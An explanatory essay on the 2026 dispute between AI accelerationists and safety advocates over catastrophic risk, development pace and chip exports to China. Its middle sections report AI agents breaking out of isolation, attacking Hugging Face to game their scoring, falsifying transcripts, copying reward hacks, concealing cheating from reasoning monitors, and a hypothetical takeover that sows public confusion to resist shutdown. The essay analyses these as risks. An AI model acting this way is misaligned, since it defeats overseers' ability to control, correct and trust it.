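# Accelerationists and AI safety advocates on catastrophic risk, the pace of AI and chip exports to China

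## Who accelerationists and safety advocates are

Accelerationists want artificial intelligence (AI) to advance as fast as possible, with few government restraints. AI safety advocates think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning mass death or people permanently losing control of events, and they want policy to reduce that risk. Both communities formed largely in the technology industry around San Francisco. Their dispute matters most in the United States, where the government decides what rules the leading AI companies must follow and whether the most powerful AI chips may be exported to China.

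In September 2026 those two decisions became one argument. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must slow down so that safety work can keep up. He also asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to ..." (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, told a San Francisco conference that "We don’t need any new laws" (Stanciuc, 2026, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). Huang and Amodei had also disagreed about China for months, according to the technology writer Parekh (2026) in *AI: Pacing 2.0*.

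Amodei and Huang each hold two positions that seem to conflict until the reader knows what the chips are for. Amodei fears a reckless AI race but wants to withhold chips from China, whose cooperation a worldwide slowdown would need. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator whom Stan quotes, made this complaint. Huang wants American companies to develop AI as fast as they can, but he also wants to sell chips to their main rivals.

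### Frontier models, compute and AI chips

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its parameters are a vast set of numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Training sets these numbers. The computer takes a small piece of text (a "token"), predicts what comes next, measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. It repeats this trillions of times. Compute is the computing power used to train a model and to run it afterwards.

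Engineers estimate training compute with a simple formula, C ≈ 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters in use at each step and D is the number of tokens. The 6 arises because each parameter takes part in about two arithmetic operations for the prediction and four more for the correction. Suppose a company trains a model with one trillion parameters on 30 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations. One advanced chip that manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need roughly 14,000 years. Fifty thousand of them, working together, would finish in about three and a half months. (These are round numbers for illustration. Companies rarely publish the real ones.)

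An AI chip is a processor that can do thousands of small calculations at once, with fast memory beside it and fast connections to neighbouring chips. Chip quality matters as well as quantity. Thousands of chips must keep exchanging results during training, so a company with slower chips needs more of them, pays for more electricity and loses more time moving data between them.

Anthropic has built much of its China policy on this. In a policy paper that The Decoder covered in *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, the company called compute the critical bottleneck. Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, that whether Chinese companies could keep making near-frontier models depended on how many chips they could get. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, described access to chips and chipmaking tools as the most significant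 factor within American control that could let China close the gap. All of these statements come from Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers. The arithmetic does not depend on Anthropic, but it establishes only that training takes a great many chips, not whether American rules keep enough of them out of Chinese hands.

Chip exports matter to the pace of development because of the American lead. If American companies slow down, foreign rivals can catch up, so the time available for careful testing depends on how far ahead the United States is. A government that withholds chips hopes to lengthen that lead. Amodei makes this connection openly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), where a single step of his plan includes both talks with China on AI safety and "holding the line on export controls" (the rules that restrict chip sales abroad).

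Accelerationists use the same link to reach the opposite conclusion. Hausenloy (2025), an AI policy researcher, describes them as invoking Chinese competition "as a shield against regulation". They argue that because China is close behind, any American restraint helps it. That argument is hard to reconcile with selling chips to China, and Hausenloy notes that Nvidia lobbied against the export controls. Huang usually answers that the United States is better off if Chinese developers depend on American technology than if they build their own.

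### Accelerationists

Accelerationism got its present name from effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that began in the summer of 2022. The name is a pun on effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that had done much to spread worry about AI. The leading voice of e/acc was a pseudonymous blogger, "Beff Jezos", whom Forbes later identified as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian quantum computing engineer, as Dodds recounts in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*. Verdon and another pseudonymous writer set out the movement's beliefs in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022).

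Verdon's argument starts from physics. Energy in a closed system spreads out until none of it is usable. The physicist Jeremy England has proposed that matter tends towards forms that speed this up, including living things. Verdon extends the idea to companies, markets and finally AI, which he treats as increasingly efficient users of energy, and concludes that humanity should build them as fast as it can and spread across the galaxy. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, an essay by a critic of both communities, points out that England's theory is speculative, that England does not apply it to economics, and that even a real tendency in nature would not establish what people ought to do.

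Verdon put the probability that AI ends in an existential catastrophe at "zero or near zero". Truthdig quotes him and his co-author as professing "no particular allegiance" to biological life over artificial life, which helps explain why some critics doubt he would mind if machines replaced people. Many supporters ignored the cosmology. Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, told Dodds that for him e/acc meant that "progress can only be cured by more progress". Another sympathiser looked for conferences and foundations and found only memes, blog posts and a loose network.

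Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, set out an investor's version of accelerationism, mainly in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023). The manifesto argues that if AI could have prevented a death and someone held the AI back, that death is "a form of murder". Andreessen had already dismissed the idea of AI killing humanity as a "category error", on the grounds that AI is only mathematics and code. Vox's *The AI industry’s civil war* (2026) illustrates the argument for speed with the tens of millions of people who have cancer and the 700 million who live in poverty, all of whom might gain from faster progress. The argument depends on the risk being small, because a serious chance that a hurried system kills a great many people has to be weighed against the lives that faster progress might save.

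Investors also suspect that big AI companies ask for rules to keep competitors out, which economists call regulatory capture, because a large company can afford safety tests and compliance staff more easily than a start-up can. Investors in start-ups have a stake in that view. Vox reported in March 2026 that accelerationists, including leading investors in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had put $100 million into Leading the Future, a political fund that backs candidates who want to override state AI laws. Anthropic had put $20 million into a rival fund.

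Huang and David Sacks, an investor and adviser to President Trump, hold a more practical version of accelerationism and are closer to power. Huang summed up this view at the September conference: no new laws, and "run as fast as you can". He dismisses the danger as flatly as Verdon does. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, reports that he told CBS the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 is zero, a few weeks after saying that labs which felt out of control should pace themselves. His tone changed, but the two remarks are consistent if Huang objects to compulsion. Sacks similarly replied to Amodei that companies do not need Washington's permission to slow down, as Bolt (2026) reported in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*. Huang also doubts the motives behind the warnings, and has suggested that the alarm over AI-driven cyberattacks doubles as a sales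 pitch, according to Hsiao (2026), in *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs*.

Accelerationists agree that the catastrophic risk is tiny, or at least that government would handle it badly. They agree on much less beyond that. Verdon argues from a theory of the universe, while Huang has a commercial interest in selling AI chips. Many in e/acc are libertarians who distrust the state, but Sacks works with it as an adviser to a president.

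### Safety advocates

The oldest part of the safety community comes from two overlapping networks, the rationalists and the effective altruists. The rationalists gathered online around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who has argued for two decades that a machine much cleverer than people would by default pursue goals that destroy them. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. They began around 2009 with global poverty, but many then moved towards longtermism, the view that preventing human extinction matters more than almost anything else because most people who will ever live may live in the far future. The starkest text from these networks is Yudkowsky's 2023 essay in *Time*, *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*, which called for a worldwide ban, backed by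 military force if necessary.

Some people with the same worries went to work at AI companies. Amodei and his sister Daniela once shared a house with Holden Karnofsky, one of the founders of effective altruism. In 2020 the siblings and about 15 colleagues left OpenAI because they thought its leadership put speed ahead of safety, and they founded Anthropic. Amodei's September essay is the main statement of this group's position, which is to build the technology but leave time to check it. According to Vox, Yudkowsky thinks Anthropic will probably get everyone killed.

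Not all company staff share their leaders' confidence either. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining (the first and largest phase of training), announced that he was resigning from Anthropic. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces his posts, in which he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He also wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "This is not a marketing stunt." His posts are useful evidence against Huang's suspicion, since a man who has just quit gains little by advertising his old employer, but they don't show that the fear is correct.

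Another group campaigns for a pause. Its founding document is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a March 2023 open letter in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute asked companies to stop training the most powerful systems for six months. Amodei thinks the idea made little sense at the time, because 2023's models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

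The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks AI research should stop as soon as possible while the US government tries to negotiate a slowdown with China (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Much of its disagreement with Amodei comes from two estimates. Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn how to make a superhuman AI reliably do what people intend, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. Amodei writes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If Lifland's estimates are right, a slowdown by American companies alone cannot give researchers enough time.

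Safety advocates agree that catastrophe is likely enough to justify government action, but they disagree about whether anyone should be building frontier models.

The line between safety advocates and accelerationists also shifts. In March 2026 Vox placed OpenAI and Google nearer the accelerationist end of the industry. Parekh (2026) wrote in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that by the evening of the day Amodei published his essay, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI had publicly agreed with his call to slow down. Either label is safer to apply to a person's position on a given question than to a company.

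Truthdig goes further and treats the whole dispute as one between closely related views, since e/acc and longtermism both hope for an enormous civilisation spread across space. That description fits Verdon and the philosopher William MacAskill, who has written that a civilisation twice as large would be "twice as good" if its people were well off. It fits Huang and Coxon much less well, because they can disagree about what should happen in the next three years without having a view about settling space.

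### Names and insults

People choose the names "e/acc" and "accelerationist" for themselves. Andreessen and the investor Garry Tan identify as accelerationists. Safety advocates call themselves rationalists or effective altruists, or just say that they work on AI safety.

"Doomer" began as an insult for anyone who expects AI to end in disaster, though journalists now use it as a plain description and some of its targets have adopted it as a joke. Amodei has tried to avoid the label. In a long essay on AI's risks, he warned against both "doomerism" and complacency, Semafor reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast coming changes*. "Decel", short for "decelerationist", is ruder and probably a play on "incel". "Safetyist" comes from "safetyism", a term Greg Lukianoff and Jonathan Haidt popularised in 2018 for a culture that treats safety as sacred. Verdon has called effective altruism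 a "death cult", but accelerationists have been insulted too, with one businessman calling e/acc a cult.

### China hawks

A third group, the China hawks, belongs to neither community but has at least as much influence over chip policy. They see the main danger as China reaching the most powerful AI before the United States does, and they judge other questions about AI largely by that risk. Hausenloy, writing in April 2025, found them in both parties, including Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Mike Waltz, who then held the same post under Trump.

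Hausenloy divides the hawks by method. Those who want to "Accelerate America" favour quick permits, light regulation and perhaps a state-backed programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Senator Ted Cruz took this position when he said that if there are going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American. Those who want to "Obstruct China" favour export controls and secrecy about how American models work. A hawk's preference depends on how dangerous he thinks AI itself is, because beating China does little good if America then loses control of the system. Hawks can therefore side with accelerationists on domestic regulation and with safety advocates on chips.

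Amodei is both a safety advocate and something of a hawk on China. In January 2026, as the Trump administration moved to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, he compared the sale to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" in an interview for Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). In September he told CBS that he has "a hawkish position on China". Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, took this as proof that he was agitating for a cold war over AI. Other safety advocates would negotiate first. Lifland would try hard for a deal with Beijing, and would turn to slowing China down only if the talks failed.

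## Whether frontier AI could cause a catastrophe

People who argue about AI catastrophe often have different disasters in mind. A terrorist could use a model to make a biological weapon. An AI system could act against its developers' intentions and become impossible to stop. A government or a few companies could use AI to gain lasting power over everyone else. Evidence about one of these dangers may not apply to the others. Some accelerationists who dismiss runaway AI worry a good deal about what the state could do with AI.

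### Misuse, loss of control and concentrated power

Misuse occurs when a person uses AI's skills to cause harm. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists biological weapons, cyberattacks and damage to critical infrastructure as the main fears. Safety advocates take all of these seriously, and Amodei lists cyberattacks and bioterrorism alongside loss of control in his September essay. Accelerationists accept part of this. Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* quotes Sacks describing Anthropic's Mythos model as "at the level of a cyber weapon". In the same interview, he said he saw "very little evidence" of an imminent catastrophe.

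Loss of control means that the AI system itself pursues aims its developers did not intend, and people cannot stop it. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes a definition of "AI takeover" that Paul Christiano gave in Toronto in November 2026. Christiano once led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and joined its foundation's board that September. In a takeover, he said, AI systems would run events on Earth as humans do today, and an ordinary person or a president could no more stop them than one citizen could stop the US military. He thinks many people would probably die, but he would count a takeover as a disaster even if nobody did, because people would no longer govern themselves. Most safety advocates regard loss of control as the gravest danger, while most accelerationists do not expect it to happen.

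Sacks worries most about concentrated power. He considers the threat from AI "Orwellian" rather than existential, according to Improve the News' *David Sacks Says AI Threat is 'Orwellian' Not Existential*. Safety advocates share some of this fear, and the two sides disagree mostly about the remedy. Amodei does not want authoritarian states to lead in AI, and Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, lists tools for authoritarian rule among the harms that justify regulation.

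### A laboratory trial of biological misuse

Researchers have tested biological misuse more directly than the other dangers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) followed 153 people with almost no laboratory experience as they worked in a biology laboratory for eight weeks in summer 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Everyone worked alone, without instructions, on five tasks that imitate the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

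The main measure was completion of the three core tasks, which four of the 77 people with AI achieved (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Accelerationists can fairly cite this result against the idea that a chatbot lets any novice make biological weapons.

However, the AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. On the task of growing human cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Combining all the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore could not rule out either that AI made no difference or that it doubled a novice's chances of success.

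The range is wide because so few people finished. The team had expected about 19% of participants to finish without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also tested novices, who may not notice when a model gives them the wrong reagent, so a trained biologist might gain more. But an attacker would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which participants did not. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case, and the models tested are now more than a year old.

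Cyberattacks don't require the laboratory work that most of the novices failed at. An AI system can carry out a whole attack on a computer, which may be why Sacks concedes the cyber risk more readily than the other risks.

### The loss-of-control argument

The case that people could lose control of AI rests on four premises:

1. AI systems will become far more capable than they are today.
2. Training does not reliably give a system the goals its developers intend.
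3. A very capable system with the wrong goals could do enormous harm.
4. Safeguards may not catch such a system in time.

An accelerationist needs to refute only one premise to reject the conclusion. But doubting all four a little does not make the risk negligible. Suppose someone gives each premise a 50% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true. The chance that all four are true is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. At 80% each it is about 41%, and at 10% each it is one in ten thousand. These numbers are only illustrations, but they help explain why informed people's estimates differ so much. To estimate the risk at zero, someone must be nearly certain that at least one premise is false.

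### Far more capable systems

Sacks expects something less dramatic than superintelligence, which is AI that far outperforms people at almost everything. In August 2025 he predicted that general models would compete with each other, that many specialised applications would be built on them, and that no single system would capture all the value (Fortune, 2025). His prediction is mainly about the number of strong systems, and several very capable systems would satisfy the premise as well as one would.

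Christiano replies by citing hundreds of mathematical findings that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. He sees "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows down. Mathematics is a favourable case for AI because a computer can check a proof, and skill at proofs may not carry over to persuading people or running a laboratory. Still, accelerationists cannot easily deny that AI could become much more capable, because the cures and end to poverty they promise would require systems far beyond today's.

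### Unintended goals

After the first phase of training, developers give a model tasks, grade its work and adjust its parameters so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The grade stands in for what the developers want. If a model can earn a high grade by fooling the grader, training strengthens that behaviour too. Researchers call this reward hacking. Christiano worries that models are already learning to game their grading (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

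The best-documented example happened at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and one of the three investigators came from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test would score them, so that they could cheat.

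The investigation has limits. The team spent six days at OpenAI, and their data left out a small part of the agents' activity. Because they had over a thousand very long transcripts, they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential details, but METR reports that no removal mattered to its conclusions, except where it marks a gap in the text.

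An accelerationist could call this a broken test. It mistakenly gave many of the agents impossible tasks, so they had no honest way to pass. On this view, hacking was to be expected, and the remedy is a better test. This explains the cheating well enough, but it does less to explain the attack on an outside company, since METR found that agents joined in even though they recognised that it was beyond their assignment. The incident is strong evidence that current training can produce agents that put a score above their instructions, but it is not evidence that the agents wanted power for its own sake.

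The Decoder reported that METR has recorded dozens of other incidents, at OpenAI and every other major AI company, in which agents acted against their developers' or users' intentions.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School tested whether one agent's cheating leads others to cheat. The 17 controlled experiments involved 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The agent could submit honest code, report the fault, or pass by cheating, which its instructions forbade. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94% of those that had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

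Vaid added an AI reviewer, which approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but this helped less than one might hope. Of 172 agents that saw a teammate's cheat, 59 still cheated, although the cheat they saw nearly always carried the label "rejected". In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Vaid also found reasons for optimism. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating, at least before the system had accepted a cheat. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one warning and 2 after two warnings. The evidence is mixed on whether agents keep cheating. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of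 those that had not. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. A Google DeepMind study from the same autumn partly addresses the first of these limitations. One of its 100 agents, which were trying to prove mathematical theorems, found a flaw in the grader without any prompting. The group then "solved" its remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes, according to tbreak. The Next Web reported in its headline that the agents had been told not to cheat and that 14% did anyway.

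These experiments do not prove that imitation drove the attack on Hugging Face. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the shared message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The agents that joined may have been the worst-behaved to begin with.

Claude's clean record is accelerationists' best reply on this premise, because it suggests that developers can fix the problem through training. Vaid is more cautious and cites another team's finding that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a rival OpenAI model. Christiano expects better grading to help for the next few generations of models, but he thinks no single current method has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science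 at Anthropic, has written that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Good behaviour in today's models is evidence for optimism, but it is unknown how far it extends to much more capable ones.

### Harm on a large scale

Many sceptics grant that agents misbehave but doubt that they could do lasting damage. The software developer Armin Ronacher shares most of Amodei's concerns but does not expect that an agent will soon start copying itself onto other computers to survive. In *P(doom)*, Ronacher (2026) argues that today's agents may be annoying, but people can turn them off once they find them. The Hugging Face attack supports this view so far, since by Amodei's own account nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

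Amodei answers that the next swarm may be much more capable and no better behaved. He worries that within 6 to 12 months one could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be very serious, but it would not be mass death or a takeover. Christiano describes a system that could reach those outcomes by working through people. It could recruit human allies and set groups with conflicting goals against one another. If a government then tried to shut it down, the system could confuse the public about whether the AI or the government was to blame (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

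Nobody has observed a system attempting anything on that scale. The step from damage on the internet to loss of control over society rests on forecasts about capabilities that don't yet exist, and it is the part of the argument with the least direct evidence. Whether that step holds depends heavily on how capable the system is. A botnet is a costly crime rather than a catastrophe if engineers can dismantle it in a week, but they might be unable to dismantle one run by a system that outthinks them.

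### Safeguards that work in time

Sacks wants to respond to problems as they appear. He told Fox Business that he is "open to evidence" and would act if there were a real problem, but not in a "knee-jerk way". Engineers made aircraft safer largely this way, by learning from each crash. AI companies also have commercial reasons to prevent failures, and the Hugging Face attack was a warning to them that did little harm.

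Learning from accidents works if the early ones are small and people can see them. Christiano doubts that they will stay visible. Gibbs quotes him as saying that AI systems "can become aware that they are being tested" and adjust their behaviour to suit the evaluator. Vaid describes a similar problem in earlier work by Baker and colleagues. When they used a monitor of a model's written reasoning as part of its training, models under strong pressure kept cheating and wrote reasoning that concealed it. A developer who saw only the reasoning might have thought the cheating had stopped.

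METR found that agents at OpenAI had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The agents had also been exchanging messages for about three days before the Hugging Face attack began. Yet they left an enormous record, and outsiders with a few days' access could reconstruct most of what had happened. Oversight after the event still works for current systems, but the attack gives much less reason to trust oversight during the event, especially in companies that run so many agents. The DeepMind experiment had the same weakness, because about 24% of its agents warned others or filed complaints but had no means of stopping the cheating.

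### How likely people think a catastrophe is

Researchers often call the probability of an AI catastrophe "p(doom)". The figures sound comparable but refer to different events over different periods.

| Who | When | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Next decade | Over 10% |
| Paul Christiano | 9 November 2026 | AI takeover, if development continues as fast as possible | Three years | "something like a coin flip" |
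| Paul Christiano | 16 November 2026 | AI takeover | One year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | 25% |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | 2026 | AI ends the world | By 2030 | 0% |

Hubinger gave his figure as a personal view. He also called the risk from existing models "low", according to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), so his estimate is about systems that companies have not yet built. Christiano's numbers are higher partly because they cover any AI takeover, including one that people survive.

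Christiano's two statements are compatible, although a steady risk of 10% a year adds up to only about 27% over three years (1 − 0.9³), and a coin flip (50%) would require about 21% a year. The coin flip assumes development at full speed, and he told Patel that the one-year risk would be "significantly more than" 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions. He also expects much of the danger to come after the first year.

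Few accelerationists put a number on the risk, and those who do tend to say zero. Verdon says "zero or near zero" without specifying a period, and Andreessen said 0% in June 2024. Huang's estimate of zero covers only the period to 2030, so it directly contradicts Christiano's view but is compatible with some of the risk that Hubinger sees in the 2030s. Sacks argues about the quality of the evidence instead of giving a number. When Bill Gates warned in October 2026 that AI could kill a billion people, Sacks responded by questioning whether any regulation could work (Terzo, 2026, *Silicon Valley Investor David Sacks Torched Bill Gates Over His Claim*).

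These figures are subjective estimates, since there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a rate. Axios notes that a 10% estimate inside an AI company can be shorthand for great uncertainty. The people who give these estimates are also an unusual sample, because those who fear AI are more likely to choose a career in AI safety and those who sell AI chips have reasons to be optimistic. In a 2023 survey, a broader group of AI researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4% for extinction or similarly permanent loss of human power within a century. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. The survey is old for this field, but it suggests that the worry extends well beyond Anthropic and that most researchers in 2023 put the risk well below the figures in the headlines.

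Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Fortune (2026). If he is right, this pattern and Coxon's resignation are both evidence against the suspicion that the warnings are marketing.

In September 2026, a few days after Hubinger's post, Sacks said "I think this is becoming a panic" in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. He had a point about the public mood. Coxon's resignation post had drawn over 110 million views, according to Axios, and many of those readers were encountering the idea for the first time. Sharp (2026), a commentator who accepts that anxiety about AI is rational, still called the conversation in that period "absurd and irresponsible" in *Some of All Fears*. But people can panic about a real danger, so the reaction does not establish how large the risk is.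 Before the Hugging Face attack, Sacks had asked for evidence. He can reasonably argue that the attack fell far short of a catastrophe, but it should shift his estimate of the risk at least a little, because it bears directly on whether agents stay within their instructions.

### Whether central control is the greater danger

Accelerationists also argue that attempts to prevent a catastrophe could cause a different one. Sacks argues that AI assistants will know a great deal about people's private lives and shape what they learn about the world, so whoever controls the assistants could watch people and feed them filtered or false answers. According to BitDegree, he considers this the most serious threat from AI and fears rules that push models to reflect the values of whoever is in power.

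Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026) quotes Sacks attacking the idea of "a FINRA for AI", a reference to the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. He expects voluntary standards and pre-release tests to gradually become compulsory, and then to shut out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He sees wide access to models as protection against both monopoly and the state, because people who dislike one model can use another.

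Part of this argument is stronger than the loss-of-control argument because it doesn't depend on a prediction about superintelligence. Governments have already spied on and censored their citizens with much weaker tools. It is also right that safety rules carry a risk, since a regulator with the power to block dangerous models could use that power against models that displease the government.

The claim that wide access is safer overall is the weak part of this argument. Regulation aside, frontier AI is already concentrated because very few companies can afford tens of thousands of advanced chips. Open-weight models spread some of that power, but their developers cannot recall them once people have downloaded them. Hong and colleagues' main result gives some support for openness, since even unfiltered models did not measurably raise the number of novices who completed the core tasks. But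 that result covers only novices using mid-2025 models, and it does not apply to cyberattacks, which Sacks himself sees as a serious risk.

Wide access also does not correct the goals that training produces. Sacks hopes that competition will stop any one system from dominating, which might work if rival systems expose one another's failures. In Vaid's experiments, agents were more likely to copy bad behaviour than to resist it, though warnings from honest agents reduced the cheating. Those agents were teammates, so the results are only loosely comparable to competition between rival systems.

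Safety advocates also have a problem, because keeping the most dangerous models inside a few companies concentrates power but protects the public only if those companies can prevent theft. Constantin reports Christiano's remark that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic and had enough access to take most of the companies' algorithmic work.

Christiano's account of an AI takeover gives safety advocates another reason to take Sacks's fear seriously. In Christiano's scenario, an AI system escapes control partly because ordinary people cannot tell whether the AI, a technology company or the government is responsible. If people already suspected the government of using AI against them, the government would find it much harder to persuade them to help switch the system off.

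## How fast AI is improving, and what happens when AI builds AI

The case for fearing a loss of control over AI depends on systems that nobody has built yet, so it matters how soon companies could build them. People debating this often confuse how fast AI will improve with how fast it should. Forecasters can try to predict the pace from evidence, but deciding how fast AI should improve also depends on what people expect the systems to do and how much risk they will accept.

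Verdon and Amodei both imagine AI far more capable than today's, but they disagree about how fast companies should develop it. Verdon hopes it will help civilisation spread across the galaxy and wants companies to hurry. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" was likely if AI's scaling laws held for only another year or two. (Scaling laws are the observed pattern that models become predictably more capable as developers use more compute.) Three months later he asked companies to slow down. Much of their disagreement comes from their different estimates of the risk.

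Huang favours speed for a different reason. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* places him among those who see AI that helps to build AI as another step in the normal course of development. On this view, no deadline is approaching, and governments can regulate AI as they do other products, after seeing what goes wrong. Evidence that AI is speeding up its own development therefore counts against Huang's position but not against Verdon's, because Verdon would welcome the acceleration.

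### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to build more capable AI. *RSI Is the New AGI* traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass people. Yudkowsky developed the idea further in the 2000s.

Rhodium Group recommends treating AI's role in building AI as a spectrum. AI companies have used AI for years to write code and tune how chips run. They now also hand whole experiments to AI agents, while people choose the goals. At the far end of the spectrum, models would design and train their successors without human help, which no company has achieved.

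According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase by May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that this almost certainly exaggerates the gain in productivity, since more code is not necessarily better code. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much as they could without it. The company thinks the real figure was somewhat lower, because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

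Tests with a measurable result are more informative. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

Anthropic also gave a team of agents the open research problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant matching the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size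 models.

AI is weaker at deciding what to try. Anthropic found 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, but the comparison favours the model because the researcher had erred in every case. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20% of the time. People still supply most of the judgement about what to try, which a fully self-improving system would have to supply itself.

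### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic has an interest in impressing customers and investors. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, who saw "some marketing" in the company's account alongside "very sincere beliefs". METR's review of the company is therefore useful. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free.

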